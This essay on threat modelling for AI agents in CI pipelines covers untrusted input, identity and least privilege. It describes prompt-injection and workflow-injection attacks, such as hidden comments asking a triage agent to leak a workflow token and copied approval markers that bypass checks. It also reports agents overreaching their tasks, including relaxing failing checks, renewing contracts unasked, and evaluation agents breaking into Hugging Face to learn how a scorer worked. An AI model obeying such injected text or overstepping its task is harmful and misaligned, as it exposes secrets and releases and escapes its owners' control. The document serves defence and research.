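# Threat modelling for AI agents: untrusted input, identity and tools, separate CI identities and protected rules

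## What a threat model of an AI agent states

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses a tool to call (such as a file editor, a search or a request to a web service), reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or someone stops it. Software teams now give agents work that used to require a colleague with an account, such as sorting bug reports, reviewing code and writing small fixes. To do this work, an agent needs credentials and has to read text that strangers wrote.

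Security engineers approach such a combination by writing a threat model, which states what an owner wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what the owner assumes is true. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, takes its four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto. The questions are what the team is building, how it could fail or be attacked, which countermeasures the team will take, and whether those were good enough.

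### A package, its agent and its release job

One example is a small public software library that many other programs install. Its source code is stored in a repository, which keeps every earlier version of the files, on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. Developers work on branches, which are parallel lines of versions, and the main branch holds what the next release will contain. Anyone can make a fork, a full copy of the repository under their own account. After changing the fork, they can open a pull request (a "merge request" on GitLab) to propose the change, which a maintainer reviews before merging. People who only want to report a fault open an issue, a public discussion thread.

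When a branch changes or a pull request arrives, the hosting service starts the package's continuous integration (CI) pipeline, the automated jobs that build, test, review and release the software. A workflow is the file that defines the pipeline's triggers, jobs and permissions. It is usually stored in the same repository as the code, so a person who can change the code can often change the pipeline too. Each job is a sequence of steps that runs on a machine called a runner. To act on anything outside that machine, the job needs a token, a string that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. A secret is a value, such as a password or a long-lived token, that the hosting service keeps hidden and gives to particular jobs.

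Two automated actors work on the package. An agent triages issues, reviews pull requests from outsiders and proposes fixes on its own branches. A release job builds the main branch and publishes the result to a registry, the public catalogue from which users install the package. The release job holds a publishing token. The agent does not need this token, but it might still be able to obtain it or cause the release job to use it.

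### Assets, adversary, boundaries, assumptions

The threat model first lists the assets. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use. All three could harm the package. Its secrets must stay secret, its releases must contain only what the maintainers approved, and the maintainers need their time and computing budget. The releases matter most, because a bad one runs on the machines of everybody who installs it.

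Next, the threat model describes the adversary. A useful description lists abilities and omits motives. Someone with only a free account can open an issue, comment, fork the repository and submit a pull request, but cannot push to the main branch or log in to the registry. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a similar adversary, who can influence the agent through prompts, repository content and outside data but cannot modify its code or infrastructure.

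A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees. The package has at least four. Outside text crosses the first when it enters the agent's input, and the agent's tool calls cross the second when they reach the hosting service. Code crosses the third when the release job takes it from the main branch, and the finished package crosses the fourth when it enters the registry.

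The threat model also identifies the principals that may cross each boundary. A principal is a person, program or service to which an owner can give permissions and attribute actions; Saltzer and Schroeder call it the "unit of accountability". An identity is the account, key or token by which a system recognises a principal. Permission covers what a principal may do directly, while authority covers everything it can bring about, including through others. An agent's authority often far exceeds its permissions. Goel describes a development agent that runs in a tightly confined container but may start CI workflows. Those workflows run with production credentials and deployment rights, so the pipeline amplifies the agent's privileges well beyond what a list of its own permissions would show.

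The last part of the threat model states the owner's assumptions. For the package, the maintainers assume that the hosting service enforces its permissions as documented, that the registry accepts releases only from a holder of valid credentials, and that nobody has stolen a maintainer's account. Goel likewise assumes that virtual machines, interfaces and workflows operate correctly. Any of these assumptions could be false, but Saltzer and Schroeder give the reason for writing them down anyway. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving it would mean showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. The list of assumptions records where the owner stopped considering threats.

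### What "untrusted" means

A part of a system is untrusted if no security property may depend on its good behaviour. The term describes the system's design, unlike "malicious", which means that whoever controls the part intends harm, and "unreliable", which means that the part fails at some rate. The maintainers of the package should treat pull requests as untrusted even from a contributor with ten years of sound patches, if only because someone may have stolen her account. The test suite is trusted, even if it is unreliable, because the maintainers use its result to decide what to merge. Trust in this sense means that security depends on the part, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

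A part of the system is untrusted if the releases would still be sound and the token still secret after that part did the worst its authority allows. Otherwise the design depends on trusting it, whatever label the maintainers have put on it. An untrusted agent can be very useful because maintainers can read its reviews and merge its fixes, provided that a wrong or hostile review cannot by itself put code into a release.

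*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard security architecture. An untrusted system sends requests across a boundary to a trusted core, where a component called the reference monitor checks each request against a written policy and allows or refuses it. The architecture follows two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, and complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority.

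For the package, least privilege means that the agent may label issues, comment, and push to its own branches, but may not push to the main branch. Complete mediation means that the hosting service checks each of those requests when it arrives. A policy is easier to write for the package than for some other uses of agents, because a request to add a label to an issue has a plain meaning and the service can allow or refuse it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent operating a web browser emits clicks and keystrokes, and that it is hard to write a sensible policy at that level.

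Many deployed agents do not work this way, because their owners have left the model inside the trusted core. If the only thing between an outsider's comment and a secret is the model's training to refuse, then the model is the reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues call the result a probabilistic trusted base and doubt that anyone can build provable defences on it, a task they describe as "perhaps impossible". Treating the agent as untrusted means taking the model out of the core and putting the checks somewhere else. This avoids the problem of making the model reliable, but the owner must decide in advance what the agent may do.

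### Error, steering and overreach

How much the checks have to withstand depends on whether the owner assumes that the agent may make mistakes, that an outsider may steer it, or that it may exceed its scope unprompted. Threat models often treat these cases as one, but they need different defences.

An AI agent can make mistakes such as misreading a bug report, deleting the wrong branch, or using a more powerful tool than the task needs. Nobody chooses these mistakes, so their rate matters. A safeguard that catches nine errors in ten reduces the damage by roughly nine tenths, depending on how severe the remaining errors are. Tests, clearer instructions, a second model that reviews the work, a confirmation prompt before deletion and an easy way to undo changes all help. So does least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mainly because it limits the damage from accident or error.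 But they don't count features that only prevent mistakes as protection. They write that a system may have so many of these features that only deliberate action is likely to cause a breach, but it would still be wrong to claim that the system provides any security.

That distinction matters when an outsider steers the agent. The usual route is prompt injection, text in the agent's input that makes it follow the text's author instead of its operator or user. An agent is compromised when an attacker chooses its actions, in whole or in part, by any route. A safeguard's average success rate is then a poor measure of security, because the attacker looks for the cases where it fails. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests and an attacker who uses the remaining 1%. Protection therefore has to come from checks outside the model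 that do not depend on how a text is worded, and from keeping credentials that could do harm away from the agent that reads strangers' text. Filters and training still make attacks harder, but the secrecy of the token cannot depend on them.

Goel ran a small experiment on how often an agent goes beyond its task, with and without an attacker. He gave a minimal agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, five tools and ran it through four scenarios, ten times each without defences and ten times with them. When the job needed only file reading and writing, the undefended agent called the command shell in 40% of runs, with no attacker involved. When repository files contained injected instructions, it followed them in 90% of runs. It went beyond its task in every run of the other two scenarios, where secrets were in the environment or pipeline scripts leaked them. Simple defences lowered these rates substantially.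 The results illustrate that an agent can go beyond its task in normal use as well as under attack, but they are weak evidence of how often a well-built agent would do so today. Ten runs are very few (four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%), the agent was minimal, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

Overreach differs from both because the action follows from the agent's interpretation of its task, so there is no hostile text to filter out and no mistake for a reviewer to catch. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives a mild example. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to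 enter into a contract. Similarly, an agent on the package that was told to get a failing build to pass might relax the check that fails.

In a more serious case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

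Cleaning the input does not prevent an agent from overreaching. The owner needs limits that hold against a capable program already inside the system, rules and logs that the agent cannot alter, and a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's guide says that authorisation and policy controls should stay effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". It also says that stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate operations, since a token already issued may keep working after the agent stops.

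Goel's threat model describes agents as "benign but fallible", which covers error and steering but leaves out overreach. That is a legitimate choice for a paper about excess privileges, but an owner who copies the model will also leave out overreach. Including it requires few changes to the package, because a rule on the hosting service that keeps the agent off the main branch works the same way whatever caused the attempt. An input filter, however, handles some steering and no overreach. Whether the threat is error, steering or overreach, limits on permission cannot ensure good work within those limits. A harmless-looking fix with a bug in it is within the agent's permissions, and only tests and review will find it.

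### What STRIDE, the OWASP lists and MAESTRO add

A threat model also needs a method for identifying what can go wrong. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat, and the modeller checks for each kind at every boundary. The package yields an entry for all six.

| STRIDE category | Meaning | An instance in the package |
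| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Passing for another principal | The agent takes an outsider's comment for a maintainer's instruction |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without authorisation | A proposed fix quietly weakens a workflow file |
| Repudiation | Acting so that nobody can prove who acted | The agent shares a maintainer's account, and the log cannot separate them |
| Information disclosure | Letting protected data out | A token appears in a public comment or a job's log |
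| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A flood of issues exhausts the agent's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one was not given | An outsider's text leads the agent to use permissions the outsider lacks |

Critics still find STRIDE too narrow for agents. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a security consultancy's blog post, attributes the problem to the diagram, because STRIDE expects each element to be a process, a data store, a data flow or an actor, and an agent can be all of them at once. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, says STRIDE lacks categories for attacks on machine learning itself, such as poisoned training data, and for agents whose goals drift from their purpose. OpenAI, however, recommends STRIDE among other established frameworks and advises modelling the agent as an actor within the company as well as a service. That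 advice resolves much of Bishop Fox's objection. It also lets STRIDE cover overreach, since an agent that rewrites a workflow file unasked is tampering, just as an employee would be.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* says that STRIDE and similar methods "must be expanded or mapped" to AI vulnerabilities, and it lists seventeen threats with countermeasures. A person working from STRIDE alone might overlook some of them, such as memory poisoning, where false content persists in what the agent stores between tasks, or overwhelming the human who is supposed to approve the agent's actions. A shorter companion list, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), ties most of its ten entries to a real incident or exploit and ends with rogue agents.

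The longer list is less useful for telling error, steering and overreach apart. It puts the spread of an agent's false statements under "attacks", though a model can produce and repeat falsehoods without an attacker. Its entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour describes the threat in one place as arising without direct malicious input and in another as occurring when attackers exploit prompt injection. An owner using the list should ask, for each entry, who, if anyone, is choosing the agent's actions.

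MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sorts threats by where they arise. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents and users. The layers help the analyst consider parts of the system that a diagram of the package might omit, such as the monitoring tools, which an attacker could also corrupt. The sorting is loose, but this does no harm when the layers are used to prompt ideas about possible threats. Huang's original article puts tool misuse in the seventh layer, whereas a later one he wrote with Steven Leath discusses tools under the third and fourth.

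### Do an agent's trust boundaries shift at run time?

Leath and Huang (2026) go further than the need for extra categories in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. They argue that classical threat modelling works because trust boundaries are relatively static, and that it fails for agents because theirs are "defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". A single message may lead the model to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the result elsewhere. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the model, which the message can manipulate, decides which ones to cross.

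The description is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow, and Leath and Huang's own evidence counts against it. Their scanner, TITO, reads source code without running the agent. On a sample agent with five tools, it found 24 assets and 169 data flows in about three seconds, and it traced a path from the chat input through the model to a dispatcher that passed on every tool call unchecked. The agent chooses its path at run time, but a threat model needs the set of possible paths, which was in the code before the agent received a message. Similarly, a company's network has boundaries even though employees decide from hour to hour which systems to open.

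The right policy changes from task to task. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue and then to summarise it. The first request requires write access to a comment box, while the second requires only read access. By the second request, the agent has text from the issue in its context, so it is a poor judge of which permissions it should have next. Wiping the context is safe but loses useful work. They regard this as an open research problem. The package can avoid most of this problem by giving the agent one narrow, fixed set of permissions for all its tasks, though this grants slightly more than each task requires.

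Boundaries can also move when somebody changes the tools or credentials. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. Maintainers should review the threat model after any such change, and the change is dangerous if the agent can make it itself. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this problem in 1975 and considered it at least as important as the static rules. They ask whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the list of those who do, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. If the agent is O'Hara and the publishing token is file X, the maintainers need the answer to be no at every level. The workflow file is a sensible place to start checking because it is in the same repository to which the agent proposes its fixes.

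## Untrusted input: text that can steer the agent

Outside text crosses the package's first trust boundary whenever somebody opens an issue, comments or submits a pull request. The maintainers cannot close this boundary, because the agent's job is to read what strangers write. They can only limit the text's effects, and to do that they need to know why a model might follow instructions in it.

### One stream for instructions and data

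A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with. For an agent, the sequence includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of every tool call so far. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of the next action as

a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is the agent's stored memory. When the agent fetches an issue, the stranger's words become part of Tr, and the model draws its next action from all three together.

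The program around the model puts a special marker before the user's turn and another before a tool's result, and a well-built program stops outsiders from forging these markers. However, nothing in the model's computation enforces this separation. Developers train their models to give an operator's instructions more weight than text in a tool result, but this creates a strong tendency rather than a guarantee.

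Training a model to ignore every instruction in its data would not work either. An agent fixing a bug needs to follow the instructions in the bug report, such as which version to install and which file to open to reproduce the crash. Siu and colleagues give the example of a text that asks for the deletion of a particular file. Depending on the context, the deletion could be cleanup the user wanted or a destructive loss of data. To tell these cases apart, a system would have to know which part of the input led to the action. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that returns this answer, but they say a real system has to infer it from the workings of a neural network, where it is not explicitly available.

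### Direct, indirect and script injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user. Siu and colleagues define it as a prompt from an authorised user that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text somewhere the agent will read it. Siu and colleagues count an attack as indirect injection only if the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

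An older definition counts any prompt inside a data input as an injection. Siu and colleagues reject it because some of those prompts are legitimate. If a maintainer of the package comments "please mark this as a duplicate", the agent should do so, provided the system can establish who wrote the comment. Their own definition is harder to apply when the attacker wants something close to the agent's task. For example, an attacker might hide a request to rate a serious bug as minor, when rating bugs is already the triage agent's job.

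The package mostly faces indirect injection, because only maintainers assign work to the agent. If they let other people start it with a comment, anyone with a free account could attempt direct injection too.

Script injection is an older flaw that doesn't require a model. Suppose a workflow pastes an issue's title into a shell command. If the title contains characters that have a special meaning in the shell, the shell may run part of the title as a command. The attacker has to supply valid code, and the standard defence is close to complete. The workflow passes the title in a variable, and the shell treats it as a value whatever it contains. Prompts have no equivalent defence. A prompt injection only has to persuade the model, in any language and any wording, so there is no list of dangerous characters to escape.

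*What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report by The Register on at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments that somebody posted to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Each post hid a shell command in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. This was shell injection, which is easy to mistake for prompt injection. The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text straight into shell code. Radware, the security company that discovered the posts, found evidence that this had happened in two cases and could not say whether anyone's code had changed. Repositories whose workflows handled the text as a value were safe from this attack, and running an agent did not change a repository's exposure to it.

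### Agentic workflow injection

The two flaws combine when a workflow calls a model. Wang, Hou and colleagues call this agentic workflow injection in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026). An outsider's text enters a prompt inside a CI workflow and influences something the workflow has the authority to do. The attacker in their threat model is almost the same as the package's, an outsider who cannot change workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets. They assume that GitHub, the runners, the model's provider and the maintainers' accounts can be trusted.

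Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may use them on the outsider's behalf. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the text influences a model's answer, and a later script runs part of that answer as code or uses it to make a decision.

Their main example contains both. OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, had a workflow that labelled new issues. When someone opened an issue, one job pasted its title and body into a prompt, below the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. The setting that restricts who may start the agent allowed everyone. The agent's final message went to another job, where a script extracted the labels and applied them. An attacker could try to misuse the agent's tools, or try to dictate its answer and let the script act on it. The script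 only added labels, so the harm from the second route was probably limited to wrong labels. The same design would be far more dangerous in a workflow where the script publishes a release. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

To find such cases, Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that analyses workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks every value an outsider controls and tracks where it goes. They first catalogued 1,033 "actions", GitHub's name for reusable components that a workflow can call as a step. For each, they recorded which inputs reach a model's prompt, which outputs contain text the model generated, and whether the action checks who started it. They used a language model for the first pass, and people who checked a sample of 100 records agreed with 95.9% of its entries.

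TaintAWI then turns each workflow into a graph of its control and data flows, including those between jobs. If tainted text reaches a prompt, TaintAWI treats all of the model's output as tainted, because nobody can tell from the workflow file how much the text influenced it. Finally, it discards any path that an outsider cannot start, such as one that needs a maintainer's approval to run. It does not count a prompt instruction to ignore injected instructions as a defence, because that instruction is part of the same text the attacker is trying to override.

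The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found a tainted path in 881, but in 362 of those an effective check blocked the outsider. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable under their threat model. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed. Issue titles and bodies were the source in 429 cases. The prompt-to-script pattern appeared in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103, with 26 showing both.

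Four existing scanners covered at most 78 of the 496 cases and none of the prompt-to-script cases. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 came from its own reports. In a sample of 400 alerts raised only by the other scanners, the researchers found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

The cases cluster heavily. Setting the number of workflows that use each action beside the number of confirmed cases gives very different rates:

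| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Approximate share | Offers a check on who started it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions offered an explicit check on the caller, but two of those 21 are among the most widely used, and their users fared much better. The check probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since people use these actions for different jobs. Copying also seems to play a part, as seven of the 26 cases that maintainers responded to are in files named summary.yml, which suggests that many owners started from one template.

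The ai-inference action in the top row sends a prompt to a model and returns text. It is not an agent, and the model has no tools, but four fifths of the confirmed cases involve it because a later step trusted the text. The package's maintainers would miss this if they looked only at what their model can do directly.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a gap in responsibility. Action developers leave access control to workflow writers, who seldom add it. Of the 881 workflows with tainted paths, only 56 had an effective check of their own, while 335 had one supplied by the action. Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on asking the model to ignore injections. The researchers recommend that actions refuse unknown callers by default and return answers of a fixed type, such as one label from an approved list. If a script accepts only approved labels, an outsider who manipulates the model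 can cause nothing worse than a wrong label.

A less effective recommendation of theirs is to pass the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, which may help the model tell the two apart. But the agent still reads the same words a moment later, and a scanner that follows issue text into prompts may no longer detect this.

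The figure of 496 counts workflows in which an outsider's text can reach a privileged operation. It does not measure how often a particular model would follow instructions in that text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the workflows may be harder to exploit than they look, because a secret is missing or the run fails for other reasons. TaintAWI will also have missed cases, because the catalogue covers popular actions best and the analysis follows only common kinds of script.

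### Attacks on public repositories

Researchers had shown that such attacks work before anyone counted the exposed workflows. Aikido Security published an early account of them as PromptPwnd, and The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports that Aikido's tests found at least five Fortune 500 companies at risk. In April 2026, SecurityWeek covered "Comment and Control", a researcher's comment-based attack that worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security company Noma extracted data from private repositories by posting an issue in a public repository of the same organisation. The agent that read the public issue could also read the private repositories, so the separation between public and private code depended on the agent's behaviour.

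Those were demonstrations, but an actual campaign ran from 21 to 28 February 2026, when an account called hackerbot-claw attacked seven repositories. According to InfoQ (2026), the account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and got its own code to run in five of the seven. daily.dev lists prompt injection as one of its five techniques. The others exploited conventional workflow flaws, including script injection through branch and file names.

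Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often people attempt prompt injection. They gathered 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments posted on GitHub between August 2025 and September 2026, and searched them for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They decided against searching for suspicious phrases because, in a trial, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models sorted it, and the researchers checked the remaining items by hand.

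The final set contained 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI agents. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Another 345 were defensive, such as those that tried to keep agents out of a form meant for people, and 374 set the language or tone of a team's own AI reviewer. The remaining two thirds came from projects that used hidden markers to coordinate their own agents.

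Forty-three is a lower bound, because Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text in public repositories, which would miss attacks written in plain view, and their archive of comments was far from complete. More than half of the attacks they found were aimed at the maintainers' own triage, review or CI agents. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first. In July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden text asking the agent that detects duplicates to put the workflow's token where a later step might publish it. The project was exposed because the same agent read text from strangers and had access to a shell and the token.

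The coordination markers create a separate risk because anyone who can comment can copy them. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded approvals or bypassed checks. If an agent accepts such a marker as proof of approval, an attacker doesn't have to override any instruction, because the project has already configured the agent to trust that text.

### Refusal by the model is not a boundary

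Models often recognise injected text and refuse to follow it, but this is not a security boundary, because a boundary has to hold for every input. An attacker can keep trying with a free account or practise on their own copy of the same model. The owner cannot tell from reading the workflow which texts would succeed, and the answer may change when the provider updates the model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

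If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.995^n, which passes one half at 139 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. The 0.5% is an average across skilled and unskilled entrants and easy and hard scenarios, so an attack on a particular agent might succeed on the third try or never. An attacker with a script could easily file 139 issues, although a watchful maintainer would probably notice before then.

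One argument for relying on models to refuse attacks is that they are improving quickly, and the evidence supports this. The gap between the best and worst models in the competition was seventeenfold, and developers have released stronger models since. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser about 1% of the time, well below the rate for its earlier models, but said this was still a meaningful risk. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and four never complied, according to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese summary of the study. daily.dev credits Claude with the only defence that fully held in the hackerbot-claw campaign.

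The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of several per cent, and nobody had tuned those attacks to the models in the replay. The fifth model, a small and fast one, complied in eight of 43 cases. Owners tend to choose such models for sorting large numbers of issues, so results for a developer's flagship may be a poor guide to how the agent that first reads a stranger's text will behave. None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed HTML comments from the input. Removing them is an easy and sensible precaution, but an attacker can write the same request in visible text, which a triage agent will usually read before any human does.

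An experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's persistence (Help Net Security, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026). The team trained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the team chose those 40 tasks from ones where simple attacks had already broken an unprotected model.

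The same team also found that training a model on more attacks can leave it more vulnerable. They trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a different tool. Unfamiliar attacks then succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks against the first copy and up to 11 against the second. The team attributes this at least partly to attack tools rewording the same few tricks, so a larger collection is not necessarily more varied. The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested. A developer's statement that it has trained a model against thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied they were.

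People also fall for deceptive messages, and companies still employ them. The comparison is fair, and it supports limiting what a deceived employee or agent can do. Much of the disagreement over refusal goes away once the owner considers how much damage one successful attack could do. If the worst outcome is a wrong label, a model that resists 99.5% of attempts is more than good enough to run unattended. That rate isn't good enough for an agent with the publishing token, because one successful attack is enough for a hostile release.

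### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two design tests help owners find dangerous combinations without estimating a refusal rate. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, published one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch the secret the attacker wants and send it out. Removing any one prevents the theft. GitLost had all three, because the agent read a public issue, had access to private repositories and could pass on what it read.

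The trifecta concerns data theft, so it misses agents that can do damage without stealing anything. Suppose the package's agent had no access to private data but could push to the main branch. The trifecta would not apply, but a stranger's issue could still lead the agent to put hostile code into the next release.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include changes to state, such as deleting files or merging code, as well as external communication. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run without supervision, which usually means human approval.

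The Rule of Two can still be too lenient. Meta at first marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but Willison objected that it can do harm even without private data. The result also depends on what the owner counts as part of the agent. The model behind ai-inference has only one of the three properties, because it reads strangers' text but has no tools. The workflow may have all three once the script that acts on the model's answer is included. Unless the test covers everything the model's output can trigger, it will pass most of the workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable.

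It can also be too strict. An agent that reads confidential bug reports from strangers and assigns each one a label from a list of five has all three properties. Requiring a person to approve every label would take more work than the risk justifies, since a script can reject anything not on the list. Neither test deals with overreach. The Rule of Two allows an agent that reads no outside text to hold powerful credentials and change anything.

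### CaMeL: separating control from data

Some systems try to enforce the separation between instructions and data that the model lacks. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models and let only one of them read untrusted text.

In CaMeL, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and how to pass results between them. An ordinary interpreter runs the program without giving the privileged model the contents of the results. When a result needs interpretation, such as to find an email address in somebody's notes, the interpreter passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a format the program has specified. Text in the notes may cause the quarantined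 model to return a wrong value, but it cannot add a step to the program.

Untrusted text could still change the data. If the user asks the agent to send a document to the address in the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute their own address, and the program will still run as planned. The interpreter therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a written policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending a private document to an address from a file other people can edit, or require the user's confirmation first. The interpreter is a reference monitor in the sense of the previous section, and it contains no model.

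Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks with attacks built in. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used a little under three times as many tokens. The guarantees depend on the interpreter and the policies being correct, and somebody has to write those policies. If the policies require confirmation too often, users will start to approve without reading. An attacker can also still get a false summary in front of the user, as long as the summary triggers no forbidden call.

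The harder limit is that the plan has to exist before the agent reads anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, so its planner writes a full set of branches in advance, with steps for the different windows that might appear. On OSWorld, a standard test of such agents, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add instructions, but they could steer the agent into a valid but wrong branch by changing what appeared on the screen, so the design needed further measures against that.

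Issue triage for the package suits this design well. The program fetches the issue, a quarantined model picks one label from a fixed list, and the interpreter applies it. Bug fixing does not suit it, because the agent has to choose which file to open next based on what the last one contained, and a stranger may have written that too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. This rule covers both jobs, but the bug-fixing agent can satisfy it only if nothing its account is allowed to do is consequential until somebody else has checked it.

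## Untrusted identity: what a name or a token proves

Limiting what an agent's account may do works only if the hosting service can tell that account from every other. Even then, an account name proves less than it seems to. Suppose a maintainer of the package comments "please look into this" under a stranger's issue, and the triage agent starts work. The stranger wrote most of the text the agent is reading, but the maintainer triggered the run. The account name identifies the triage agent as the one acting only if that agent has an account of its own. The agent is presumably acting on the maintainer's behalf, although the system may keep no record of that.

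Identity checks often fail because a designer treats the answer to one question about identity as the answer to another. For example, a workflow may accept a run because a maintainer triggered it, and then treat all the text in the run as the maintainer's. The hosting service records who wrote each comment, which account triggered each workflow and which account each token belongs to, but the model receives only text and cannot verify any of this.

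Siu and colleagues treat source authorisation as a separate security property, which an agent has if it carries out only commands from authenticated sources. They count logged-in users and system processes as authenticated, and web pages, outside files and logged-out users as unauthenticated. The package needs a finer distinction, because a stranger with a free account is logged in, and GitHub can identify the account that posted the issue, but the stranger doesn't have permission to instruct the agent.

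### Authentication, authorisation and stolen tokens

Authentication establishes which identity is making a request, and authorisation decides whether to allow it. When a stranger tries to merge a pull request, GitHub authenticates the account correctly and then refuses the merge. Neither check establishes who is using the account, or why.

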